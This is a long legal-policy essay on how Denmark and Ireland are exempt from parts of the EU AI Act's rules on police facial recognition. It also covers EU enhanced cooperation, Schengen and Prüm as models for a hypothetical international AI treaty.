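Clauses in Protocol 21, on Ireland, and Protocol 22, on Denmark, exempt the two countries from some rules made under Article 16, which the Lisbon Treaty added in 2009. The exemptions apply when the rules govern how national authorities process personal data in police cooperation and criminal justice. Although the treaty term is "cooperation", lawyers in both countries take the exemptions to cover ordinary domestic investigations.

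Who would be exempt therefore depended on which legal power the EU used. If the EU had been able to ban live facial recognition under its single market power, the ban would have bound Denmark and Ireland too. The exemptions come from the protocols and would apply even if the recitals did not mention them.

Ireland's exemption, unlike Denmark's, applies only where Ireland is outside the EU rules on the form of police or judicial cooperation in question. Ireland may join such rules one at a time, but it must then also accept the data protection rules that go with them. It has joined an EU scheme through which police forces exchange facial images. *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill* (McLaughlin, 2025), a briefing for the Irish parliament, notes that the scheme requires Ireland to set up a database. The exemption from the AI Act is strongest in purely Irish investigations and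 probably does not apply when Irish police handle images under that scheme.

Denmark has no general right to opt in to individual laws covered by its opt-out, because its voters rejected a proposal to allow this in 2015. Verdoner (2025), in *The Danish opt-out*, describes an exception for measures that build on the Schengen rules. Denmark can adopt such a measure within six months, which creates an obligation to the other Schengen states under international law. As of mid-2025, it had adopted every such measure.

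### What still binds both countries

Christensen and Lentz (2025), in *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse* ("Police use of facial recognition"), write that the AI Act does not apply to Danish police. But the exemption described in Recital 41 covers only some of the Act's provisions. It does not include Article 5(1)(e), for example, so Danish police still may not use AI to build a face database by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

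Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems also still apply. Developers have to test and document these systems, and police who use them have to follow the instructions and put trained people in charge. Private companies in both countries must follow the whole Act.

The EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement also applies in both countries through national law. Police may use biometric data to identify someone only if this is strictly necessary and authorised by EU or national law. *Ireland's AI Act Exemptions*, a guide by the law firm William Fry, adds that Irish measures must still comply with the EU's general data protection law and respect fundamental rights.

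Denmark and Ireland are also parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, and their opt-outs from EU law do not exempt them from its requirements. Christensen and Lentz discuss a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia. Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify a man who held a one-person protest in the metro, and then to find and arrest him. The court held that a state using this technology needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live use.

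### Ireland's law on recorded footage

The Irish government decided in June 2023 to let the police, An Garda Síochána, use biometric technology. Its first outline of a law, published that December, referred to "biometric identification", a term used in the AI Act, but the Bill it published in December 2025 referred to "biometric analysis", which does not appear in the Act.

Under the Bill, biometric analysis meant using software to find and sort human features in footage from an investigation. Officers could search many hours of recordings for every appearance of an unknown man, or trace the movements of someone they had already identified. Comparing a face with a database of named people counted as biometric identification, which the Bill excluded. The Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures government approval to publish legislation* predicted that the software would save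 thousands of hours and spare officers having to review large amounts of child abuse material by hand.

The Dáil, the lower house, passed the Bill on 13 May 2026. The Seanad, the upper house, was due to hold its first debate on the Bill on 27 May and to resume detailed work on amendments on 11 June (Seanad Éireann, 2026). The Bill became law on 16 July, but each part takes effect only when the justice minister orders it.

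The Irish parliament's *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* bars officers from searching in real time and requires a member of staff to check that results are reliable before the police use them. The police commissioner must keep a written list of all uses. The commissioner must also draft a code of practice, assess its effect on human rights and consult bodies such as the Data Protection Commission. Both houses of parliament must approve the code.

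A High Court judge will monitor how the police use the software, and the government intends the judge to report to the prime minister every year. But unlike Article 26(10) of the AI Act, this Act does not require officers to get authorisation for individual searches. It also sets no minimum delay between recording and searching, although a parliamentary committee recommended one in 2024. The code of practice could add one.

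Critics focused on the new term. Á Costello and Cronin, a law lecturer and a civil liberties campaigner, objected in *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights* that the AI Act's definition of identification does not require a database of *named* people. On their reading, officers who match an unknown face in one recording with a face in another may already be identifying someone. They also pointed out that the Bill let police categorise people but did not define categorisation.

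Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use* reports that the independent senator Alice-Mary Higgins called the term a way to "sidestep" EU safeguards. The justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, replied that the AI Act applies directly, whatever the Irish parliament does. *Humpty Dumpty's Wall of Biometric Bamboozlement*, a critical article in the newsletter The Gist, also quotes him as saying that Ireland was drawing its own distinction "irrespective of what the AI Act says".

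These two statements are compatible, since a national definition settles what Irish law permits and cannot change an EU regulation. But the minister's reply to Higgins did not mention that recital 40 exempts Ireland, at least in domestic investigations, from the main safeguard she had in mind, authorisation by a judge. Á Costello and Cronin do not mention the recital either, and McLaughlin's briefing lists authorisation among the duties attached to this kind of search. Much of the argument was about whether Ireland was evading a rule that may not have applied to it.

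### The late amendments

The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* (2026) reports that the government added further powers in the Seanad shortly before the summer break, when there was little time for debate. It argues that these powers create a loophole for police across the EU, because a foreign force that wants to avoid asking a judge could send its footage to Ireland and have officers there analyse it.

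A comparison of the final Act with the Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025), in the version that the Dáil first passed, confirms that the powers grew:

- Officers may now use biometric analysis to cooperate with a police force or similar authority outside Ireland. The Act does not limit this to EU countries.
- In such cases, suspicion of any criminal offence is enough. For Ireland's own criminal investigations, the offence must be one that can carry at least five years in prison.
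- Officers may also search for someone who threatens the security of another state.
- The Dáil's version let officers trace an identified person "for the purpose of localising" that person. The final text has "including" before those words, so finding out where someone is has become one permitted aim among others.

The Act is less clear about foreign footage. Under section 43C(5), officers may use biometric data only from material that the Irish police obtained "in the course of the relevant investigation concerned". On a narrow reading, the amendments let them search Irish recordings for a suspect whom French police believe to be in Dublin. But the text does not rule out a wider reading, under which footage that French police send them also counts as material they have obtained and the loophole exists.

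Other limits would make the loophole less useful. Each analysis has to be necessary and proportionate, although the Act presumes that it is if officers follow the Act and the code of practice. French police would remain bound by Article 26(10), and a French court might treat a request to Ireland as their own search. Ireland's exemption is also weakest in this kind of work, because it does not apply where Ireland has joined the relevant EU cooperation rules. The claim that Ireland has undermined protection throughout the EU therefore goes further than the Act supports. Parliament could remove much of the doubt by insisting that the code cover footage from abroad.

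### A promise to follow Article 5

In December 2025, the Irish cabinet also approved work on a second law, which would allow biometric identification using a database, live and in recorded footage. The Government of Ireland said the purpose of live identification "will comply with Article 5 of the EU AI Act". Recital 40 exempts Ireland from the part of Article 5 that restricts live identification, so the government was committing to a rule that probably did not bind it in domestic policing.

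If the law matches that promise, Irish police could use live identification only for purposes such as finding missing people, averting a threat to life or locating suspects in the most serious crimes. The promise covers only the permitted purposes, but Article 5 also requires a judge or an independent authority to authorise each use beforehand, except in urgent cases. The announcement did not mention this requirement for live identification, so Higgins and other critics would have good reason to check whether the draft includes it.

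### Denmark's press releases

Denmark authorised police facial recognition without passing a law. In June 2024, the justice ministry announced that a trial in child abuse investigations would become permanent. The software compares a victim's face with images the police already hold and shows the 100 closest matches. An investigator then works out who the child is. The trial used up to 400,000 images. In an evaluation, the police found that the software had more difficulty with younger children.

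The second announcement came on 5 September 2024, after the government had reached an agreement with four other parties. Police could now use facial recognition to look for suspects in cases such as murder, rape and serious assault, in state security cases, and in "manhunts" for dangerous offenders. The agreement allowed police to search video collected for a specific case but excluded live use. Police leaders had asked for the technology partly because gangs were hiring young Swedes to commit murders in Denmark. Copenhagen's police started a pilot project.

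Denmark was therefore stricter than the AI Act on live identification, which the Act allows for some purposes. Christensen and Lentz doubt that police will keep live and later identification separate during a manhunt. Officers in a hurry could collect video from nearby cameras and search it almost at once, and the Act treats identification without a significant delay as live. Since the Act's ban does not bind Danish police, the main restriction on them was the 2024 agreement, which did not define the boundary between live and later identification.

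Christensen and Lentz's main objection concerns recorded footage. The EU's law enforcement directive requires a clear legal basis for this use of biometric data, and they argue that a brief political decision does not provide one. In a December 2024 memo, the police listed the offences for which officers could use the software but said the list was not exhaustive. The police's own data protection officer thought the software needed a proper legal basis only if it became a permanent tool. Christensen and Lentz reject that distinction because officers in a pilot project process the same sensitive data.

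Denmark has since passed a law to enforce the AI Act's bans. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the law took effect in August 2025 and named the supervisory authorities and the penalties. Parliament was due to consider a replacement in March 2026, but a general election interrupted the process. The AI Act applies in Denmark subject to the justice opt-out, so the law does not by itself subject the police to the limits covered by the opt-out.

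### Old opt-outs and new technology

The Danish opt-out came to cover live facial recognition because it applies to a whole policy area, so its scope grows whenever the EU passes a new law in that area. An AI agreement that exempted a country from everything to do with "policing" would likewise exempt it from future rules on tools that nobody has yet invented. Negotiators could instead exempt the camera state specifically from (d), so that it would have to request another exemption if members later agreed on limits for, say, police drones.

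These opt-outs can also separate rules that lawmakers designed to work together. The AI Act's definition of biometric identification applies both to the limits on police, which do not bind Denmark, and to the high-risk rules, which do. Under Protocol 22, Denmark does not have to follow the EU court's rulings on those limits. Verdoner finds that the court often bases a single judgment on both rules that bind Denmark and rules that do not, which makes it hard to say how much of the judgment applies there. A ruling on what counts as biometric identification could raise this problem.

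Both countries have stayed closer to the EU's rule on live identification than they had to. This does not show that the rule is unnecessary, since both governments could see what their neighbours had agreed, and Ireland referred to Article 5 directly. They differ more from the EU on searches of recorded footage, where neither had introduced the authorisation that Article 26(10) requires. A government may find it easier to copy a well-known ban than a procedure that slows down everyday police work.

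A country that copies an EU rule into its own law also gives other countries less assurance than one that is bound by the rule. Ireland's parliament could repeal a law modelled on Article 5 at any time, and Danish parties could replace their current agreement, which excludes live identification, with one that allows it. A Swede visiting Copenhagen has to rely on the current agreement, data protection law and human rights law, because the AI Act's ban on live identification does not bind Denmark.

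That uncertainty could eventually affect cooperation between courts. Verdoner warns that Denmark's absence from common EU standards on suspects' rights may make it harder for Denmark to take part in schemes that depend on mutual trust. Facial recognition could raise the same problem if a court elsewhere in the EU had to decide whether to rely on a match that Danish police had made without anyone authorising the search.

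## Enhanced cooperation: how a group goes further inside shared institutions

Enhanced cooperation lets at least nine EU members use the Commission, the Council and the Parliament to make a law for themselves when other members refuse it. Opt-outs, such as those of Denmark and Ireland, instead let a few members stay out of rules that the rest wanted. The Amsterdam Treaty introduced enhanced cooperation in the late 1990s, but nobody used it for about a decade. Böttner (2022), in *The Instrument of Enhanced Cooperation*, counts five uses up to 2022.

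The next case of enhanced cooperation may be on recognising parenthood across borders. The Council of the EU's *Recognition of parenthood* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, EU justice ministers recorded that they could not agree unanimously on rules for this. Members must already recognise a parent from another EU country for some purposes, such as the right to live there, but not for inheritance or decisions about medical treatment. This gap could affect around 2 million children, according to a 2022 estimate. The Brussels Times' *EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact* (2026) quotes Ireland's justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, as saying that a compromise text now "paves the way for enhanced cooperation" after almost four years of deadlock.

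### From deadlock to law

The conditions are in Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. Articles 326 to 334 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, set out the details. The usual order is:

1. The members fail to agree. The Council must establish that the Union as a whole cannot reach the goal "within a reasonable period", which makes a smaller group the last resort.
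2. At least nine states send the Commission a request that sets out the scope and objectives of their plan.
3. The Commission proposes that the Council authorise the group, or explains to the states why it will not.
4. The European Parliament gives or refuses its consent.
5. The Council authorises the group, normally by qualified majority. All 27 governments vote, including those that intend to stay out.
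6. The Commission proposes the law itself. Every government may join the Council's debate on it, but only the participants vote.
7. The law binds only the participants, and other members may join at any time.

The parenthood plan has completed only step 1. Family law measures with cross-border effects normally need unanimity in the Council, which under enhanced cooperation means unanimity among the participating states. Those states can agree unanimously to switch to majority voting, except on military and defence matters.

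A group can use only powers that the EU already has, except those that belong to the EU alone, such as trade policy. Böttner explains that this prevents a "second Union" from forming inside the first without every member's agreement. States that want to go beyond the EU's powers need a separate treaty, as the first Schengen states did.

### Protection for outsiders

Article 326 forbids a group to undermine the single market, put up trade barriers between members or distort competition. Article 327 adds that the group must respect the powers, rights and obligations of members outside it, and those members must not obstruct the group. If a group's law conflicts with general EU law, general EU law prevails. Böttner concludes that a group cannot use the procedure to release itself from existing EU rules, so the procedure is no substitute for an opt-out.

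Participants also pay the costs of their cooperation, except the institutions' administrative costs, unless all 27 governments decide otherwise. Countries negotiating to join the EU do not have to accept the group's laws as a condition of membership.

The minimum of nine member states also gives smaller countries some protection. Philippart points out in *Defragmenting the Single Market through 'Enhanced Cooperation'* that the six large states of the recent "E6" initiative have more than 70 per cent of the EU's population, yet would still need three others to join them.

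A state that wants to join later notifies the Council and the Commission, which has four months to confirm its entry. If the state does not yet meet the conditions, the Commission tells it what to do and sets a date to re-examine the request. After a second refusal, the state can appeal to the Council, where only existing participants vote. Böttner argues that entry conditions must therefore be objective and within any member's reach. Latecomers must also accept all the laws the group has already made, including any that kept them out.

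### The record

| Subject | Go-ahead | Members at the start | Latest count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law applicable to divorce | 2010 | 14 | 17 (2017) | Law adopted in 2010 |
| Unitary patent | March 2011 | 25 | 25 | Laws adopted in 2012 |
| Financial transaction tax | January 2013 | 11 | 10 | No law |
| Property of international couples | June 2016 | 18 | 18 | Laws adopted in 2016 |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | 2017 | 20 | 25 | Law adopted in 2017 |
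| Loan for Ukraine | Early 2026 | 24 | 24 | Law adopted in February 2026 |

The divorce rules determine which country's law applies when a couple from different countries separates. Kreilinger and Wolfstädter (2017), in *European integration via flexibility tools*, counted 17 participants. The later rules on couples' property apply in a different group of states. Böttner lists twelve states that take part in both schemes and nine in only one. A couple can therefore face common rules for their divorce but national rules for their property, the kind of patchwork that critics of à la carte integration expect.

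The European Public Prosecutor's Office investigates crimes against the EU budget. Its founders needed no separate authorisation because the treaties provide a shortcut for some criminal justice measures. The office was handling more than 3,600 cases at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approved to join European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026). Hungary refused to join under Viktor Orbán, but its new government applied in May 2026, and the country became the 25th participant on 2 August.

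Only Denmark and Ireland are now outside the European Public Prosecutor's Office, and both have treaty opt-outs. Wahl's *Hungary joins EPPO* (2026) explains that Hungary's entry turned the prosecutor's founding law into ordinary EU law, so every future EU member will have to join. Telex's *Hungary joins European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026) reports that Ireland expects to finish the legislation it needs to take part by 2027. Here enhanced cooperation worked as multi-speed integration, although no deadline forced anyone to catch up.

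The loan for Ukraine went through much faster. On 18 December 2025, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion at no cost to Czechia, Hungary or Slovakia. The other 24 states sent their request two days later. Parliament consented by 499 votes to 135, with 24 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs approve “enhanced cooperation” for €90 billion EU support loan to Ukraine* (2026). The Council adopted the loan law on 24 February.

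Under the Council of the EU's *Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan for Ukraine* (2026), the three member states that stayed out have their budget payments adjusted so that they do not finance the loan indirectly. Any of them that joins later must share the risk on money already lent.

Enhanced cooperation spared the three outsiders the cost of the loan, but the plan also required a change to the EU's long-term budget, which any of the 27 members could veto. Hungary blocked the change, as *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan* (Vysotska and Protz, 2026) reported on the day the loan law passed. Orbán's stated reason was an interruption in Russian oil supplies through the Druzhba pipeline, according to Belga's *EU formally approves €90bn Ukraine loan and 20th Russia sanctions package*. Hungary's veto held up the money until the spring,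 when the oil was flowing again.

Governments have also used the procedure as a threat. Italy opposed the European arrest warrant in 2001 and gave in when the Commission and Parliament proposed going ahead without it. In 2014, by contrast, the Council rejected enhanced cooperation for a law against discrimination, partly because it wanted consistent protection of basic rights. That choice has delayed the law, which the members had still not agreed on when Böttner wrote eight years later.

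### Why the tax failed

The financial transaction tax was meant to take a small percentage of each trade in shares, bonds and derivatives. Many members opposed it in principle, so its supporters quickly turned to enhanced cooperation. Nine years after they were authorised to proceed, they were still discussing the Commission's proposal and a Franco-German alternative from 2019.

Philippart, who works for the European Commission but was giving his own views, argues that enhanced cooperation attracts members when it produces a "club good", a benefit that participants can keep to themselves. Outsiders have little reason to join if they get the benefits anyway. A patent valid across 25 countries is worth more to companies than one valid in nine. The prosecutor attracts members for a different reason, which is that criminals who avoid its territory may move their fraud to countries that have not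 joined.

This fits the tax, although Philippart does not apply it there. Participants would have collected the revenue, but they also risked losing trade to financial centres outside the group. An earlier plan for car taxes, which the EU considered handling through enhanced cooperation in 2005, also failed. Böttner thinks the willing states probably did not want to carry a burden that the others escaped.

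Another problem for the transaction tax was that its supporters had agreed to have one before agreeing on what to tax. Each participant could still veto the text, because EU tax law requires unanimity. The patent group, by contrast, started from a text that most governments already supported, and the Ukraine group started from a sum and a financing plan that EU leaders had just approved. Proceeding without opponents seems to help mainly when the remaining states want roughly the same law.

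### Spain and Italy against the patent

A European patent used to be a bundle of national patents, each with its own legal effects. In 2000, the Commission proposed a single patent for the whole Union. The main obstacle was language. The European Patent Office would grant each patent in English, French or German, and Spain and Italy objected to the exclusion of their languages. In November 2010, the Council recorded that it lacked unanimity. Twelve states asked for enhanced cooperation the following month, thirteen more followed, and the Council authorised all 25 to proceed in March 2011.

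Spain and Italy asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision. The Court's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber), 16 April 2013* (2013) records their main arguments. They claimed that patents fell under competition rules, where the EU has exclusive power and enhanced cooperation is not allowed. They also argued that the procedure was meant to accommodate states not yet ready to take part in a law, and that the Council was misusing it to push them out of a difficult negotiation and remove their veto over languages. Finally, they denied that the Council had acted only as a last resort and said that the patent would harm the single market.

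The Court rejected every argument. It held that the patent fell under the single market, an area where the EU and its members share power. When the treaties require unanimity, only the participating countries have to agree, so the Council had not evaded that requirement. The group could also adopt rules that Spain and Italy would never have accepted, as long as the rules did not stop those countries from exercising their own powers and rights.

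The Court of Justice of the European Union was more cautious about the last-resort requirement, according to the press release issued with the judgment. It accepted that not every failed negotiation justifies a smaller group, since governments would otherwise stop looking for compromises. But it found that the Council had examined the question "carefully and impartially". Negotiations had begun in 2000, and governments had discussed many language arrangements without finding one that could pass.

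The Court therefore checked how the Council had reached its conclusion rather than deciding for itself whether another compromise was possible. It set no minimum period for negotiations. The legal scholar Monika Szwarc concluded that judicial control of the conditions had been "illusory to date". Other critics think enhanced cooperation should be available only when members disagree about whether to act at all, not when they disagree about the details. Böttner replies that the treaty makes no such distinction, and that the alternative would often be a watered-down compromise or no law.

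Böttner has the better reading of the text, but the critics are right that the last-resort condition has become flexible. The patent took a decade to reach the last resort. The Commission presented its first proposals for the Ukraine loan on 3 December 2025, and 16 days later ambassadors declared that agreement among all members was impossible. Ukraine needed money by the second quarter of 2026, so a "reasonable period" was bound to be short. But a group that wants to move quickly will be tempted to describe its project as urgent.

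Italy later joined the unitary patent scheme. The European Patent Office's guide *Legal framework* lists only Spain and Croatia as non-participants. Spanish companies can still obtain the patent on the same terms as everyone else.

### Votes for members of the European Parliament from outside

Article 330 takes away non-participating countries' votes in the Council but does not mention the Parliament. Members of the Parliament (MEPs) from those countries therefore vote on laws that will not bind the people who elected them. How much their votes matter depends on the Parliament's role, which varies by subject. On taxes, governments only have to consult the Parliament, but the Ukraine loan went through the ordinary legislative procedure, which makes it an equal lawmaker with the Council. Czech, Hungarian and Slovak MEPs could vote on the loan although their countries would not pay.

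The argument against these votes rests on the democratic principle that the people who must obey a law should also be its authors. *EU constitutional standards of democracy in differentiated integration* (Curtin and Patrin, 2021) starts from this principle, which it takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. An MEP from a country outside the group can help impose a law on people who cannot vote that MEP out. If the nine member states with the fewest seats formed a group, they would have 80 of the Parliament's 720 seats, and the other 640 MEPs would come from countries outside it.

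Defenders answer that MEPs represent the citizens of the whole Union, not their home states. A parliamentary resolution summarised by Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, calls for keeping the EU's single set of institutions to guarantee the equality of all citizens. A group's law may also affect outsiders. Curtin and Patrin note that decisions lose legitimacy when they are made without the people they affect, and that decisions made inside the euro area have often affected countries outside it. The party politicians whom Kröger, Lorimer and Bellamy interviewed sided with the defenders.

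The case for letting every MEP vote is strongest at step 4, when the Parliament decides whether a smaller group is good for the Union. It is weaker once the group writes its own law. States outside the group already have a say through the Council's open debate, and their MEPs could keep the right to speak and propose amendments without voting. But the Parliament would then have a different set of voting members for each law, and cross-border parties would find it harder to bargain over several laws at once.

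### The procedure in an AI treaty

In the imaginary AI agreement, suppose that commitment (b), on testing and securing the most capable models, does not make it into the core because several of the thirty governments refuse to let others inspect their companies' work. The treaty could let the rest go ahead on these terms:

1. After twelve months of failed negotiations, the conference of all thirty members may record a deadlock. It may do so sooner if a scientific panel finds that the danger is urgent.
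2. At least ten governments, a third of the members as in the EU, send a request to the treaty's secretariat.
3. The secretariat checks the request against the core and publishes its opinion.
4. The conference authorises the group by a two-thirds majority of all members.
5. All members may attend the debates on the testing rules, except when the group discusses how developers protect their models from theft. Participants decide by a two-thirds majority among themselves.
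6. Participants pay for the testing. All thirty continue to pay for the shared secretariat.
7. Once every member has joined, (b) becomes part of the core.

The transaction tax shows why majority voting in item 5 matters. If each of ten governments could veto the tests, the group might spend years arguing over which models to cover.

If the threshold depends only on the number of states, ten countries without a leading developer could adopt strict rules and have nothing to test. The treaty could require the group to include the countries where most of these developers work, but those countries could then prevent it from starting. It would probably be better to let any ten countries begin and apply the tests to every advanced model sold in their markets, wherever its developer is based. Some developers might still prefer to work from countries outside the group, and item 5 would not stop them.

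In the EU, the Commission can refuse to propose an authorisation, which protects outsiders from a badly designed plan. To do the same, the secretariat would need more power than treaty secretariats usually have, and governments may not want to give international officials that much influence over AI. A published opinion from the secretariat would at least force the group to answer objections before the vote.

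The group's main duty to outsiders would be to treat them equally. A developer from a country outside (b) should be able to have its model tested for the same fee and under the same standards as a local developer, just as Spanish companies can obtain the unitary patent. Participants should also warn outsiders when a test reveals a serious danger. In return, outsiders should not obstruct the tests, for example by ordering their companies to withhold information from the testers.

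The treaty could govern later entry by copying the four-month limit and setting conditions that any state can meet. The poor state could qualify by using another member's laboratory. A newcomer's obligations would also have to cover the period before it joined. The European Public Prosecutor can investigate crimes committed in Hungary since June 2021, five years before Hungary joined. Under (b), developers in a newly participating country should likewise have to test the advanced models they already have in use. Otherwise, they could release as many as possible just before their government joined.

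The EU's safeguards also depend on a court where outsiders can bring challenges, although it has so far given the Council wide discretion. An AI treaty could use a small arbitration panel with fixed deadlines. The panel would need the power to suspend a rule that discriminated against outsiders and to overrule participants that rejected a qualified applicant.

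## Schengen and Prüm: agreements begun outside the treaties and later absorbed

Governments that want to go further than the rest of the EU can also sign a separate treaty among themselves and bring its contents into EU law later. They don't need nine participants or the Council's permission to sign it. Five states did this with the Schengen agreement on open borders, and seven did it with the Prüm Treaty on sharing police data. Both times, most of the text became EU law, including for countries that had not helped write it.

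### Schengen from 1985 to 1995

In the 1970s, the European Community, the EU's forerunner, discussed a passport union for its citizens. *Costs and Benefits of Differentiated Integration* (Gaisbauer, 2010) explains why three members saw little to gain from it. Britain and Ireland already shared an open land border, and travellers from the continent would still have to cross the sea. Denmark already had a passport union with its Nordic neighbours and expected political trouble if it stopped checks at the German border.

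These three could block a common scheme, so Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed their own agreement at Schengen, in Luxembourg, on 14 June 1985. In it they mostly promised to abolish border checks. The detailed rules took another five years, because a country that stops checking passports depends on its neighbours to check them at the outer border. The convention of 1990 therefore covered external borders, visas, asylum claims and police cooperation. It also created the Schengen Information System, a shared database of wanted people and stolen objects. A committee of ministers settled the remaining details unanimously.

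The convention came into force in 1993, but the database was late. The five founders, along with Spain and Portugal, began lifting border checks only in March 1995, and France kept some checks longer. By the end of 1996, every EU member except Britain and Ireland had signed.

### What absorption had to settle

A protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam brought Schengen into EU law on 1 May 1999. A British minister had told parliament that the rules would apply "to all Member States except the United Kingdom and Ireland" (Hansard, 1997).

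Governments first had to decide which rules they were absorbing. The protocol listed the 1985 agreement, the 1990 convention, the treaties by which other countries had joined, and the ministers' decisions. The Irish Times' *An Area Of Freedom, Security, And Justice* put the total at about 1,500 pages. The Council then had to match each rule to an article of the EU treaties. That choice affected who could change the rule later, because the EU's institutions had more say over borders and visas than over policing. Governments could not agree where the Schengen Information System belonged, so a fallback clause placed it under policing.

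Britain and Ireland kept their border checks. They could ask to join some or all of the Schengen rules, but the thirteen participants had to agree unanimously. Both asked for police cooperation without open borders. Britain also sought to join the EU border agency, Frontex, but in 2007 the EU's Court of Justice upheld its exclusion because Britain did not take part in the border rules that the agency served.

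Norway and Iceland were outside the EU but had shared passport-free travel with Denmark, Finland and Sweden for decades. If only the EU members had joined Schengen, Sweden would have had to guard its long border with Norway. Under a 1999 agreement, Norway and Iceland apply the Schengen rules and discuss new ones in a joint committee, but they have no vote. If either rejects a new rule, its participation ends unless the committee finds a way to continue. Each country therefore consents to each rule separately, but refusing one puts its whole participation at risk, which comes close to what Eriksen calls dominance.

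Countries that joined the EU later had to accept the rules in full. By 2025 the Schengen area covered 29 countries. Although Schengen is now part of EU law, governments have repeatedly brought back border checks in response to crises, according to the *Schengen Declaration* by GdP, a German police union.

### Prüm, from seven states to the whole Union

Prüm also began with blocked proposals. In 2001, Germany's interior minister, Otto Schily, suggested a European riot police force and a European database of violent demonstrators. Gaisbauer reports that both ideas failed in the Council. Germany then worked with its neighbours. Walsch (2008), in *Europeanization and Democracy*, writes that much of the Prüm Treaty came from Germany's earlier agreements with Austria and the Netherlands. Germany wanted one central database, but its partners preferred to link the national ones.

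Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain signed the treaty in the German town of Prüm on 27 May 2005. In its first article, they agreed to propose, within three years of its entry into force, moving its contents into EU law. The Schengen texts had contained no such plan.

Germany and Austria began comparing DNA records in December 2006. A month later, Germany took over the Council presidency and asked ministers from all 27 members whether they supported absorbing the Prüm treaty into EU law "1-to-1". Britain, Ireland, Poland and the Czech Republic had financial, legal or technical doubts. The journalist Judith Crosbie reported that Germany was prepared to use enhanced cooperation if they refused.

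On 15 February 2007, ministers agreed to bring the main parts of Prüm into EU law. They left out a right for police to cross a border without permission in an emergency, which Britain and Ireland opposed, according to EUobserver's *EU cross-border police pursuits blocked*. Rules on armed air marshals and on advisers who detect false documents also stayed outside EU law. In June 2008 the Council adopted two decisions, one on data exchange and one on the technical details. They applied from 26 August, according to Parltrack.

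Britain withdrew from many EU police measures in 2014, including Prüm. A year later, its government asked parliament to support opting back in (Hansard, 2015). Britain has since left the EU but still exchanges Prüm data with it under their trade agreement. The Council of the EU's *Implementation of the provisions on information exchange of the “Prüm Decisions”* (2026) also covers the non-EU members of Schengen.

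The Prüm II regulation of 2024 adds facial images to the system and lets countries exchange police records if they choose. Denmark is outside the regulation because of its justice opt-out, while Ireland has joined.

### How a query travels

Suppose German police find DNA at the scene of a burglary and want to know whether Austria has a record of the person who left it. Kietz and Maurer (2006), in *From Schengen to Prüm*, describe a search in two stages, the first anonymous and the second not:

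1. A German laboratory turns the sample into a DNA profile, and the German contact point sends the profile to Austria without a name.
2. Austria's system compares it with stored profiles. Each of these has a reference number but no personal details.
3. Germany receives an automatic answer, "hit" or "no hit". A hit comes with the reference number.
4. German officials use that number to ask Austria who the person is.
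5. Austria supplies what its own law allows.

Fingerprint searches work the same way. For vehicles, however, officers can read the owner's details directly (Wahl, 2020, *Debate on Broadening Prüm Data Exchange Network*).

The first three steps can take minutes, but the last two often took far longer because national rules on legal assistance differ. Under Prüm II, the country holding the record must normally send basic details within 48 hours of a confirmed match, unless a judge's authorisation takes longer. European Interest reports that the European Parliament also secured a human check of matches. Privacy Web's *Nieuwe EU verordening gaat uitwisseling van politiegegevens faciliteren* describes a central router that will carry the queries. The router needs one link per country, instead of the 351 links needed to connect 27 countries in pairs. The records remain in national databases.

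A DNA match does not mean the same thing in every country. In 2005, Britain's DNA database held profiles of 5.24 per cent of its population, compared with an EU average of 1.13 per cent, because Britain kept profiles even for minor offences. Police in a country with stricter rules on keeping profiles might take a British match as a sign of a serious criminal past, and faster exchange leaves less time to notice such differences. *Automated data exchange in Prüm II*, by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the new regulation assumes equal protection across countries when protection is uneven.

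### From a small group to a common rule

Schengen and Prüm developed in much the same way. A few governments that already agreed on the aim negotiated without those that opposed it, and they had a working system before they asked everyone else to join. Germany could therefore present results from Austria instead of only a forecast.

Staying out then became a greater disadvantage, because both agreements produced what Philippart calls a club good. Police can search one foreign database in a network of two countries and 26 in a network of 27. Under Schengen, citizens of countries outside the agreement still had to queue at borders that their neighbours crossed freely. By the time the remaining governments had to decide, the text was finished and they had little chance of getting a better one, so they had to weigh accepting it against being excluded.

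Gaisbauer argues that this route always ends in à la carte arrangements, because reluctant states use their veto over absorption to pick the parts they like. They usually want the databases. Both cases fit this argument, although "always" is a strong claim to base on two cases. Prüm had the smaller agenda and lost only a few clauses, while Schengen needed lasting exemptions for whole countries.

### Rules that others wrote

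The European Union Committee of Britain's House of Lords examined Prüm while ministers were still absorbing it into EU law. Its report, *Prüm* (2007), welcomed closer police cooperation but criticised how the governments had gone about it. Germany had supplied no impact assessment and no estimate of what the system would cost other countries. Its own costs had been about €900,000, while British officials expected start-up costs of around £31 million.

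Five months after the Prüm treaty was signed, the president of the European Parliament said he had never heard of it. The Parliament later had only a right to be consulted on the decision to bring the treaty into EU law. Its opinion was due by 7 June 2007, which left ministers two working days to consider it before the meeting at which Germany hoped to adopt the decision. Nobody consulted the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, who sent an opinion anyway.

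Schengen had set a poor example of oversight and transparency. According to *EU*, a note to a parliamentary committee from the civil liberties group Statewatch, the Treaty of Amsterdam gave the European Parliament no role in absorbing the Schengen rules. The EU did not publish the full set of rules in its official journal until September 2000, more than a year after they became law.

National parliaments had to approve Prüm, but Kietz and Maurer point out that by then the parliaments could only accept or reject it. Their earlier involvement varied by country. In Walsch's account, Belgium's parliament had no role before the final vote, while Austria's government reported each step to a parliamentary committee and made changes in response to critics. The Dutch parliament could veto each stage if it objected in time. Some governments therefore chose secrecy, which the treaty's form did not require.

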